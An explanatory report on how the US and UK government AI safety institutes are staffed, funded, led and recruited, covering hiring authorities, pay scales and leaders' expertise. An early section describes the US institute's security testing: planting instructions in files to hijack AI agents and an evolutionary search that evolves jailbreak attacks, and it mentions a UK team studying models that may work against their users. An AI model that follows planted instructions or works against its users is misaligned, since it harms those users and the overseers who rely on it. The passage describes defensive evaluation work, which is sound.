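# How government AI safety institutes are staffed: technical credibility, political appointment and independence

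## What are government AI safety institutes, and who works in them?

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Most of its work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023, and several other countries followed. The minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in a written answer, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), that the British institute exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them.

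A government AI safety institute assesses what AI models can do. It owns no frontier model and cannot order a company to change one, so its main resource is the staff who make those assessments. Arguments about these institutes therefore quickly become arguments about who works there.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In 2025 the US institute, then called CAISI, and its British counterpart tested systems from two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, for security weaknesses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency that houses the US institute, announced the work in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). In a briefing six months later, NIST (2026) described how such testing is generally done.

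Testing begins with a memorandum of understanding, because no law gives the institute a right to see a company's models. Under the memorandum, the company lets testers use a model before and after its release. The company also waives its terms of service so that testers may jailbreak the model, or bypass its safeguards. The institute gives its results to the company in confidence. During 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

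Some of the institute's tests run automatically and measure a model's general skill at software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. Others check whether a model could help with a cyberattack or with a chemical or biological weapon. For those, the institute chairs a taskforce of specialists from across the government, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy.

The security tests show best why the testers' skill matters. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as reading email and moving files, and an attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in something it reads. The institute's staff built a replica of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, so they could see whether a planted instruction drew an agent off its task. Because real attackers adapt, testing against a fixed list of attacks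 tends to make a model look safer than it is. So the staff also built a system that runs an evolutionary search, keeping the attacks that work best and varying them, and they measure how much of this searching it takes to break each model. If the search finds no successful attack, that means only that these testers found none with the effort they made, so anyone judging the result has to know something about the testers.

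The last step is reporting the findings. In the 2025 case, OpenAI and Anthropic published posts describing the improvements they had made, and NIST's announcement referred readers to those posts for details. The institute needs no agreement to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In April 2026 it evaluated one from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NIST published the findings under its own name. Some of the institute's plainest public verdicts have therefore been on models whose developers never invited it to test them.

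In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy outlet Transformer. In November, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That is probably too broad, because NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and has since issued guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation under the institute's newest name.

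As Transformer points out, no federal agency or AI company is legally required to listen to the US institute, and the British one also lacks direct regulatory powers. A regulator can levy a fine even if people doubt its competence, but an institute has an effect only if companies trust its testers with unreleased models, and officials and the public believe what the testers report.

An institute can test a model and still have little influence on what the government does about it. In 2026 the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Institute staff seem to have tested the technology days earlier, but in Transformer's account their results had little influence on the decision. The article also notes that the safety documents for those models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US institute with none.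 The US institute may have found some that went uncredited, because it shares its findings in confidence and a company may fix a weakness without saying who found it.

### Three names for the US institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST under its executive order on AI (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). On 3 June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A week later NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told the agency's advisers that the centre would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government (*NIST Announcements*, 2025).

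Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under its new name, in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He had a point about testing. NIST said in September 2025 that the institute had been helping American developers with security for the past year, which includes time before and after the renaming. But the institute's stated aims shifted towards commerce and rivalry with China, with more weight on foreign models and on resisting foreign regulation of American products.

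In September 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The order led to the institute's third name, and by October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost item for item.

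Through all this the institute has stayed inside NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. The organisation charts in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* show the neutron research centre and the facilities office but not the institute. No statute defines the institute's duties, though a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in mid-2026.

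### Budgets and headcount

The Associated Press put the US institute's funding at 10 million dollars a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. The US figure matches the ceiling in Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, which assigned the institute "up to $10,000,000", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The institute received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is roughly half a percent of NIST's 1.85 billion dollars in funding. NIST gives the institute's existing base as 11 million dollars and has asked for 16 million more in fiscal 2027.

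The British figure is harder to confirm. DSIT (2026), the last annual report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the UK institute's parent until July 2026, opens with the institute's staff and testing record but not its spending. The one-eighth ratio implies a British budget of about 80 million dollars. Transformer reports that the UK institute receives almost six times as much as the American one, which it counts as receiving 15 million dollars because it includes half of a two-year, 10-million-dollar loan from a federal technology fund. That implies a British budget of just under 90 million dollars, so the two outlets roughly agree about the British money and differ over which American money to count.

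American funding may increase, but the amount is uncertain. Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year, though he told a House hearing in July 2026 that the need was closer to $100 million.

DSIT reports that the UK institute has grown to over 100 technical employees and has tested more than 30 advanced models. There is no matching official number for the US institute. NIST's budget lists 93 positions for all of its AI work in fiscal 2026, including the institute's. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US one. If that ratio refers to technical staff, the US institute has around 30, but the article does not define its count, so this estimate could be well off. The budget request would add 34 positions. NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

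### Kinds of post

NIST lists each of those 34 positions by title, which gives a fair picture of whom the US institute wants to hire. Twenty-nine are technical, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, two specialists in offensive cyber work, and various computer, data and physical scientists. Two carry the title "member of technical staff", which is common at AI companies and rare in government. The five non-technical positions cover programme management, analysis and administrative support.

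A director oversees the researchers, sets priorities, and deals with companies and the rest of government. Some institutes also have a chief scientist, who is responsible for the quality of the methods. The best-known technical figure at the US institute is Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. He earlier led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend. Policy staff negotiate agreements with companies and turn test results into advice that ministers can use.

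Many of the rest are there for a limited time, including secondees, whose usual employers lend them for a fixed period. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that the US institute should similarly recruit talented people for "tours of duty", since they could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. The US institute also gets expertise from people it doesn't employ, through research agreements with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with the research organisation RAND, and with several universities.

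Britain makes more use of senior advisers whose roles span the institute and the centre of government. Jade Leung, formerly the UK institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister, became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. When the government reorganised its departments that summer, he publicly warned that random reorganisations drive civil servants away (Raconteur, *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*), which a civil servant inside the institute would have found much harder to say.

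Across these jobs, the law distinguishes political appointees from career officials. Elected leaders or their ministers choose political appointees and can usually remove them at will. Career officials are civil servants hired on merit, who normally stay when the government changes. Most of NIST's scientists are career officials, but the president nominates its director. The head of the US institute doesn't fit neatly into either category. The post needs no Senate vote, but in April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days.

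### Independent from whom?

Independence here means the freedom to reach and report findings without pressure, but the term is of little use unless it is clear where that pressure would come from.

AI companies are one source of pressure on an institute's independence. An institute needs their permission to test unreleased models, and it recruits from the same small pool of experts as they do. Staff may own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. The US institute is officially industry's point of contact, a role that could involve assisting companies as well as examining them.

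Effective altruism is an advocacy movement that uses evidence and reason to find how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for a large part of AI safety research. Many of its members also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which can make even a small risk of human extinction a major concern. Critics worry that an official with these commitments will interpret ambiguous results as signs of danger. Funders linked to the movement also support the press. Transformer, a publication that argues for a stronger US institute, discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism.

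An institute would find it hard to avoid all these pressures at once. If it hired no one from AI companies, it would rely more on nonprofit researchers, many of whom live on grants from funders close to effective altruism. If it also excluded those researchers, it would struggle to find people who could run the tests.

Politicians also have authority over the US institute. It has no legal independence, although the Associated Press (AP) described it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Its director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. A commerce secretary changed the institute's name and stated purpose by announcement. The AP article also reports, citing two unnamed former officials, that a White House office recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US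 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already relayed a report that three of them would move there.

The UK institute has no legal separation from ministers either. DSIT named the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council as functionally independent parts of the department, but not the institute. Later in the month of that report, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

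## How do the institutes recruit, and what can they pay?

AI safety institutes compete with AI companies for the same engineers but must hire under civil service rules. Those rules determine who can apply, how freely a manager can choose, and how much the institute can pay. Both the American and British institutes rely on exceptions to these rules. The American exceptions speed up selection but do little to raise pay, while the British ones roughly double it.

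### A US hire, step by step

The US institute, CAISI, has advertised for research engineers on its Agent Security team, which looks for ways to hijack AI agents or bypass a model's safeguards. Before CAISI can advertise such a job, NIST has to assign it a federal occupation and a pay band. NIST classified this one as information technology management, in the top two bands of its scientific and engineering career path. Federal standards for that occupation then applied, so CAISI asked applicants for this security job to show experience of customer service and attention to detail.

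The hardest requirement to meet is a year of specialised experience. An applicant for Band V, the top band, must have built state-of-the-art software for training, running or evaluating AI, or have advanced expertise in deep learning, attacks on machine learning systems, or cybersecurity. Education doesn't count towards qualifying, so an engineer without a degree can qualify on experience. For a post on its Frontier Assessment team, CAISI also wanted Band V applicants to have led technical teams and projects.

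An agency must also hire through a legal route, called a hiring authority. In ordinary competitive hiring, which NIST calls delegated examining, the agency assesses applicants from the general public, sorts them into quality groups and gives preference to military veterans within each group. Managers once had to choose from the three top scorers. Under the "Rule of Many", NIST can now send a manager any number of qualified applicants, though an applicant who meets the minimum standard may still not be sent to the manager.

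The institute used a faster route, direct-hire authority, for both of these posts. Section 3304(a)(3) of title 5 of the US Code allows this where an agency has a critical hiring need or a severe shortage of candidates. After giving public notice, the agency can hire any qualified applicant without ranking the field or applying veterans' preference, according to *Direct Hire Authority*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency.

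NIST couldn't always use direct hire for AI engineers. In 2012 it introduced permanent direct hire for most of its senior scientific posts but left out three occupations, including information technology management. It added all three in April 2019 through the Federal Register notice *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2019). A separate direct-hire authority covers science, technology and cybersecurity posts across the whole government until the end of 2028, according to FedManager's *OPM Extends Direct Hire Authority for STEM, Acquisition, Cyber Jobs*.

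Even with direct hire, NIST has to post the institute's openings on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* describes an opening for an AI research scientist, advertised there from 4 to 29 December 2025. The job required US citizenship, which rules out the many AI researchers in the United States who aren't citizens.

NIST's human resources office checks each application against the written requirements and reads at most two pages of the résumé. It refers all qualified applicants to a selecting official, who can choose any of them. CAISI did not identify that official in its adverts, or anyone higher up who has to approve the choice. It invited applicants to answer four optional essay questions and to certify that they had not used a language model to write the answers.

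This arrangement lets a manager who knows the field choose someone who is unusually good at breaking models over a well-credentialed generalist. It also makes a poor choice hard to challenge, because there is no ranking to compare it with.

The chosen applicant has to pass a drug test and a check of suitability for federal employment. CAISI did not list a security clearance as a condition for either post, though anyone working with classified material would need one. New staff must confidentially disclose their financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year after that.

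The job is probably temporary. CAISI told applicants that it could extend the appointment "up to four years without further competition", which suggests a term appointment (a federal job with an end date). New staff may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the agency dismisses them unless officials certify in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. They can consider the "organizational goals of the agency or the Government" as well as the person's performance.

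Some federal jobs, known as the excepted service under section 2103 of title 5, fall outside the competitive hiring rules. NIST's guide to its hiring paths includes excepted-service routes for veterans, people with disabilities and recent graduates. Another excepted-service route, Schedule C, is for confidential or policy-making posts, and many political appointees enter government through it. The institute's engineers did not need any of these routes, but its leaders may have used one.

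### How the first US leaders arrived

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, chose the institute's first leadership team in two rounds. In the first, announced in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* of 7 February 2024, she named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly was a special assistant to the president for economic policy at the White House. Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser and had earlier been an associate director in its Information Technology Laboratory, as TIME noted. Kelly was appointed while NIST was still setting up the institute, before most of it was in place.

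Raimondo added five more people in April, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Paul Christiano, whose appointment had already caused a dispute, became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models. He had worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and started the testing project that became METR.

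Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, came from another Commerce agency, the Economic Development Administration, where she managed operations for 300 staff. Mark Latonero moved from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to lead international work. The other two came from universities. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was a social anthropologist who ran an AI division at the University of Southern California and had managed government research programmes for over a decade. Rob Reich, a political scientist, took public service leave from Stanford to become senior adviser.

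Four of the seven came directly from federal jobs, and of the five people in the April announcement, only Christiano had worked for a frontier AI company. The department seems to have wanted people who could build an agency and deal with the rest of government, and to have relied on Christiano for much of its knowledge of frontier models.

In explaining the selection, Raimondo said that the country needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" and that the department had chosen people who were the best in their fields. She did not say whether the department had advertised the posts, how many candidates it had considered, or which hiring authority it had used. The department may have held a competition that she did not mention, since such announcements rarely describe procedure. But an outsider cannot tell from the announcement whether these were career or political appointments.

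Axios, which received the April announcement before other outlets, published two endorsements of Christiano. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, called him "precisely the caliber of expert we need". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw the hiring as evidence that the department was serious about dealing with AI risks in a neutral and balanced way. Neither discussed how the department had found him.

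Little is public about how the institute's later directors were recruited, either. Collin Burns held the post for four days in April 2026. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy and the White House science office, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the institute's acting director.

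The hiring route affects how easily a later administration can remove someone. A career official who has completed probation has some protection from dismissal, while a Schedule C appointee has almost none. Burns's quick removal doesn't show which he was, because even a career official has few protections in the first days of a job.

### The British route

In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit through fair and open competition. In practice, a department advertises the post, publishes its criteria and assesses every applicant against them. The Civil Service Commission regulates this process and allows exceptions, including for some temporary posts and secondments.

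Judging by CAISI's job adverts, the UK's AISI tests applicants' skills more directly than CAISI does. According to its *Careers* page, AISI asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, then gives them one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. It then holds two to four interviews, including a conversation with the leadership. CAISI's adverts mentioned no coding test, though a selecting official might well set one.

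The biggest difference is in nationality rules. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and will sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Security vetting partly offsets this advantage. Not every role needs vetting, but the two lower levels the institute describes usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from California could therefore join the institute but be unable to work on its most sensitive projects.

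The institute has used the exceptions to open competition in its own recruitment. The AI Safety Institute, as it was called until February 2025, advertised one technical post under the contract type "Temporary (not fair and open)", for 12 to 24 months. The post was open as a secondment or as a loan, which moves a civil servant from another department. This legal category lets the institute fill a post without a full open competition, provided the appointment has a time limit. Some secondees stay on an outside employer's payroll. Similarly, the US government can bring in part-time experts as "special government employees" who keep their other jobs.

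The institute's technical staff are also exempt from the pay framework for other digital specialists in the civil service. Each receives an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which is paid with the salary and is theirs to spend as they like. IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineer*, a copy of one of the institute's adverts, lists a base salary of £35,720 at the lowest level, which the allowance raises to a total of between £65,000 and £75,000. The top two levels have the same base salary, £68,770, so a promotion from one to the other raises only the allowance.

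The allowance has one drawback, which is that the institute pays pension contributions of 28.97% on base salary only. A DSIT advert for a research engineer on £85,000 gave the contribution as £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full amount. That figure is probably a mistake, because the careers page and a later advert from the AI Security Institute both specify base pay only. On the base salary for that level, £42,495, the contribution would be about £12,300.

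### One research engineer, three employers

An experienced research engineer who could get the top rate at either institute would be in Band V of NIST's own pay system in the US. The system began as an experiment in 1987, and Congress made it permanent in 1996. It has five broad bands instead of the fifteen grades of the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, and NIST designed it to link pay more closely to performance.

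NIST's pay ceiling is still the top of the General Schedule. Its pay chart for the San Francisco area, *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), sets Band V pay at $184,950 to $197,200, so an outstanding engineer in that band can earn only about $12,000 more than an adequate one. The same ceiling applies in Washington, where the lower cost of living makes it worth slightly more.

In Britain, a research engineer could earn £145,000 on the institute's AI control team, which studies how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. According to JobLeads' *Research Engineer*, a copy of the job advert, that includes £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 allowance. The employer's pension contribution would add just under £20,000.

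The two maximums are equal when a pound is worth $1.36, which is close to its value in recent years, so the two institutes offer roughly the same cash at the top. But Britain has gone much further beyond normal government pay. Its institute pays this engineer more than twice her civil service base, while the American one pays her what other senior federal staff can already earn.

An AI company would pay her in salary and equity, a stake in the company that she would typically earn over about four years. Companies usually publish a salary range, because California law requires one in job adverts, but they don't have to disclose the value of the equity. The company row in this table is therefore an invented offer, with the salary set at the federal maximum so that only the equity differs.

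| Employer | Cash per year | Equity per year |
|---|---|---|
| US institute, top of Band V | $197,200 | None |
| UK institute, top level | £145,000 | None |
| AI company (invented offer) | $197,200 | $200,000 |

On those assumptions she would give up half her income, or $800,000 over a four-year term, by choosing the US institute, even though her salary would stay the same. Real offers vary widely, and a frontier company may well beat the institute on salary too. Equity is also risky, because shares in a private company can be hard to sell and may end up worth far less than the company estimated, though in a fast-growing company they may be worth much more. No government pay scale can match that part of the offer, however high its salaries.

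Congress is considering a partial remedy. The U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Obernolte's bill to write the institute into law, would let it hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay rates, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which Obernolte offered six days after introducing the bill, would remove that limit. The limit matters because the institute has asked for 29 new technical staff in fiscal 2027 alone, and paying half of a team on a different scale from the rest could cause problems.

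### Who applies, and who stays

Members of both parties in Washington accept that lower pay and slower hiring put the government at a disadvantage. Kratsios made the point about pay at the July hearing that FedScoop covered. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor of a bill to modernise the hiring of technical staff, said critical federal roles go unfilled because companies hire faster and pay more (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025). She was referring to federal agencies in general and gave no vacancy figure for the institute.

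Low pay probably doesn't explain the US institute's small size. The UK institute has at least three times as many staff, and its maximum salary is about the same. That salary may attract more engineers in London than in San Francisco, where their alternatives may pay better, but the American budget is a more obvious limit. At the Band V ceiling, $10 million would pay about 50 people, with nothing left for benefits or computing. Higher salaries would attract better applicants, but without a larger budget the institute could hire fewer people.

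Pay affects who applies. The engineers most willing to take a pay cut include those who have already made money at an AI company, those early in their careers, and those who care strongly about the work. The UK institute openly recruits this last group, asking for "mission-first owners" on its careers page, which is sensible when companies can outbid it. But people who will give up half their income to test AI models are more likely than most to believe that AI is dangerous, which adds to critics' worry about bias. The same salary can also deter people with large mortgages or families to support, whatever they think about AI.

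Short terms favour people who have a job to return to. A professor on leave or an employee on secondment can take a two-year post at little risk, whereas someone who would have to resign from a permanent job may hesitate. Kratsios's "tours of duty" would bring in recent knowledge of frontier models, which is valuable in a field that changes every few months, but the people who came would already be thinking about their next employer.

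Slow vetting makes this worse, because a good applicant may have another offer within days. Few figures on the AI institutes' own hiring times are public. The best comparison is with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which competes for some of the same specialists. It had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA was rebuilding after staff cuts the year before, so its backlog may be unusually large. A much smaller backlog could still be a problem for an AI institute, since NIST wants to add only 34 positions.

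Turnover is easiest to see among the institutes' leaders. Two directors left the US institute within months in 2026, and the Associated Press reported in November that others had left too, without saying how many. The British institute has been steadier, but its careers page now describes two of its best-known scientists as former leaders, Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director. In November 2026 the same page listed no open technical roles. The institute may have filled its posts or been between hiring rounds, or its move to the Cabinet Office that summer may have delayed recruitment.

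## What counts as adequate technical credibility?

Someone has technical credibility when the relevant experts accept them as competent to judge the technical work. This is hard to define for an AI safety institute because its work requires at least four kinds of expertise that are rarely found in one person: measurement science, frontier-model research, hazards such as cyber or biological weapons, and running a public body.

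### Four competences, and what goes wrong without each

Measurement science is the study of how to design tests and how far to trust their results. Suppose testers ask a model twenty times for help with a cyberattack, and it refuses every time. A model that helped once in every twenty requests would still pass that test more than a third of the time (0.95 to the power of 20 is about 0.36), and an attacker who asked it a hundred times would almost certainly get help. If a model complies in none of *n* independent attempts, the testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate of compliance is below about 3/*n*, which is roughly 15% for twenty attempts and 1% for three hundred. An institute without this expertise would report only that the model refuses such requests.

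Testers also have to decide what to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives an example in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. When an agent books a flight, the usual test checks only whether the final booking is correct. If the agent made a huge mistake along the way, testers will miss it unless they look at every step.

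Experience in frontier-model research matters most for interpreting negative findings. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or never got past its safeguards. Someone who has trained such models has a fair idea which explanation is right and what to try next. Without that person, an institute may report that a model lacks an ability when its staff merely failed to draw it out.

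Testers need to understand a hazard to judge how serious a result is. If a model fluently describes a laboratory procedure, a machine-learning researcher can check the description against a textbook, but a biologist who has done similar work knows which steps beginners usually get wrong, and so can tell whether the model offered anything that a library doesn't. An institute without such people could raise the alarm over harmless answers and miss a dangerous one. The US institute relies on specialists from its cross-government taskforce for much of this knowledge.

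Running a public body means handling the work before and after a test, including negotiating access to a model before its release, hiring under civil service rules, defending the budget and getting findings to officials while they are still deciding. The institute's tests of Mythos and Fable seem to have had little influence on the export controls, and more skilful testing would probably not have changed that.

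### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

Nobody can master all four fields, so the question is how well a leader needs to know each one. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it without being able to do it oneself. People acquire interactional expertise by talking to practitioners over a long period. Reading isn't enough, because practitioners leave much of what they know unwritten, such as whose results they ignore.

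Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but had never worked as one. A physicist in the field set some questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine researchers then compared the two sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The test was small, and it didn't cover practical work such as building a detector.

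A chief scientist needs contributory expertise in measurement science or frontier-model research, preferably both. Somebody has to devise new tests when the existing ones fail on a new kind of model, and catch errors that the staff have missed in their own work. Interactional expertise in the hazards themselves is probably enough, because a chief scientist can work with biologists and security specialists who have contributory expertise.

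A director needs contributory expertise in running a public body. On the technical side, interactional expertise should be enough, but a few briefings won't provide it. A director who is told that a model refused twenty requests should think to ask who made the requests and how hard they tried to get it to comply. When two senior scientists disagree about a model, the director should be able to work out what they disagree about.

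Interactional expertise also goes out of date without regular contact with practitioners. Collins maintained his by spending time with physicists, and Collins and Evans describe this kind of expertise as parasitic on the people who do the work. A director whose best scientists resign loses both their skills and the conversations the director relied on to keep up with the field. AI changes fast enough for this loss to matter well before a term of office ends.

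### The backgrounds of the US institute's leaders

Judging by their training and earlier jobs, none of the six people below covered all four competences.

| Leader | Role at the institute | Training | Previous posts | Competences covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, named February 2024 | Law | White House economic policy adviser | Running a public body |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer, named February 2024 | Electrical engineering | NIST's chief AI adviser; associate director in its Information Technology Laboratory | Measurement science; some experience of running a public body |
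| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, named April 2024 | Mathematics; doctorate in computer science | Led a team at OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center | Frontier-model research; some measurement science |
| Collin Burns | Director for four days, April 2026 | Computer science | Technical staff at OpenAI and then Anthropic | Frontier-model research; some measurement science |
| Chris Fall | Director, April to July 2026 | Doctorate in neuroscience | Office of Naval Research; Department of Energy; vice-president at MITRE | Running a public body; some knowledge of hazards |
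| Arvind Raman | Acting director since July 2026, while also directing NIST | Doctorate in mechanical engineering | Dean of engineering at Purdue University | Measurement science in the physical sciences; management |

A career is only a rough guide to ability, and several of these entries are debatable. Christiano's is the easiest to support. The Commerce Department credits him with pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare its outputs.

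Fall's strength was in managing science. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, according to MeriTalk. He had also been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). His work there and on defence programmes at the White House science office brought him closer than any of the others to the people who study weapons. But none of the six made a career in cyber or biological weapons.

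Raman has practised measurement science himself. NIST's *Arvind Raman* describes his research on the atomic force microscope, which senses a surface with a tiny probe, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) says he is known for work on vibrations. Users of the microscope must separate the shape of the sample from the behaviour of the probe, much as AI testers must separate a model's ability from the quirks of a test. Collins and Evans call this kind of experience referred expertise, because it helps a person make sensible judgements about another science. It should help Raman question error bars well, but it won't enable him to judge whether a tester has got the most out of a language model. He is also still learning how government works, because NIST is his first federal post, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

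### Does the director have to be a frontier-model researcher?

There is a decent case that only a frontier-model researcher can lead one of these institutes. A director who can't judge the work may be unable to judge the deputies either. An administrator who picks a poor chief scientist might not find out for a long time, because a bad evaluation looks much like a good one until a model does something the testers had ruled out. Engineers who give up half their income to join will also care whether the director understands what they do. And a company's staff will find it harder to give evasive answers to a director who has trained similar models.

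The alternative is an administrator with a strong technical deputy, which is how the US institute began. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), Kelly managed and oversaw the institute and coordinated with the rest of government, while Tabassi led the main technical programmes. Christiano joined two months later as a second deputy, adding expertise in AI models to Tabassi's expertise in measurement.

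Under that team, the institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and tested models from both companies before the end of the year. This refutes the word "only", but it doesn't show that a researcher would have done worse in Kelly's place. The later directors also offer little to compare her with. Burns, the first frontier-model researcher to get the job, held it for four days, too short a time to judge how he would have done it. Fall held it for three months, and Bennet notes that a Commerce official told reporters his appointment had been interim from the start.

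Making a researcher the director also takes them away from technical work, because directors spend their days on budgets, hearings and dealing with other agencies. In an institute as small as the American one, moving the best evaluator into that job would noticeably reduce its capacity for evaluations.

An administrator with a technical deputy can lead an institute credibly only if the deputy has real authority over methods and findings. The deputy's expertise is no safeguard if the director can rewrite a technical conclusion without giving reasons. If there is only one such deputy, a single resignation could also remove most of the institute's technical credibility. Where deputies have that authority and there is more than one of them, a director who can follow the technical argument seems adequate. A frontier-model researcher who can also run an agency would be better, though the US institute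 has not yet had one who stayed long enough to demonstrate this.

### A director with no technical background

Sean Cairncross, national cyber director from August 2025 to November 2026, is a clear example of an administrator. He advised the president on cybersecurity and coordinated policy across the government, so his office differed from an institute that runs tests. But six months before the US institute's October 2026 report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to co-manage the institute, according to a senior Commerce official in an account relayed by CNA.

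Cairncross had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and head of the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a federal foreign-aid agency. At his confirmation hearing in June 2025, the Democratic senator Gary Peters pointed out that both previous directors had extensive cybersecurity experience and asked how he would make up for lacking it. "It's true I do not have a technical background in cyber," Cairncross answered. He added that he had dealt with foreign attacks as a user of computer systems, had managed thousands of people and billions of dollars, and would surround himself with smart people and take their advice. Press reports quoted only part of this reply, but the full exchange is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript, *Nomination of Hon. Sean Cairncross, Robert Law, James Percival, Kevin Rhodes* (2025).

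Peters had also asked Cairncross what he would do first if a foreign adversary were attacking federal networks through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that defenders hadn't previously known about. Cairncross explained the term roughly correctly and listed sensible steps, from working out the damage with other agencies to patching the flaw and warning companies. This looks like the beginnings of interactional expertise, but he could have prepared the answer, and it doesn't show whether he could have followed an argument between two specialists.

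His supporters included Chris Inglis, the first national cyber director, according to The Record's *Trump’s national cyber director nominee grilled about his resume, proposed spending cuts* (2025). The committee backed him 11 to 1, not counting proxies, with Peters in favor, according to a memo by its chief clerk (Kilbride (2025), *Business Meeting on June 30, 2025*). The full Senate confirmed him that August.

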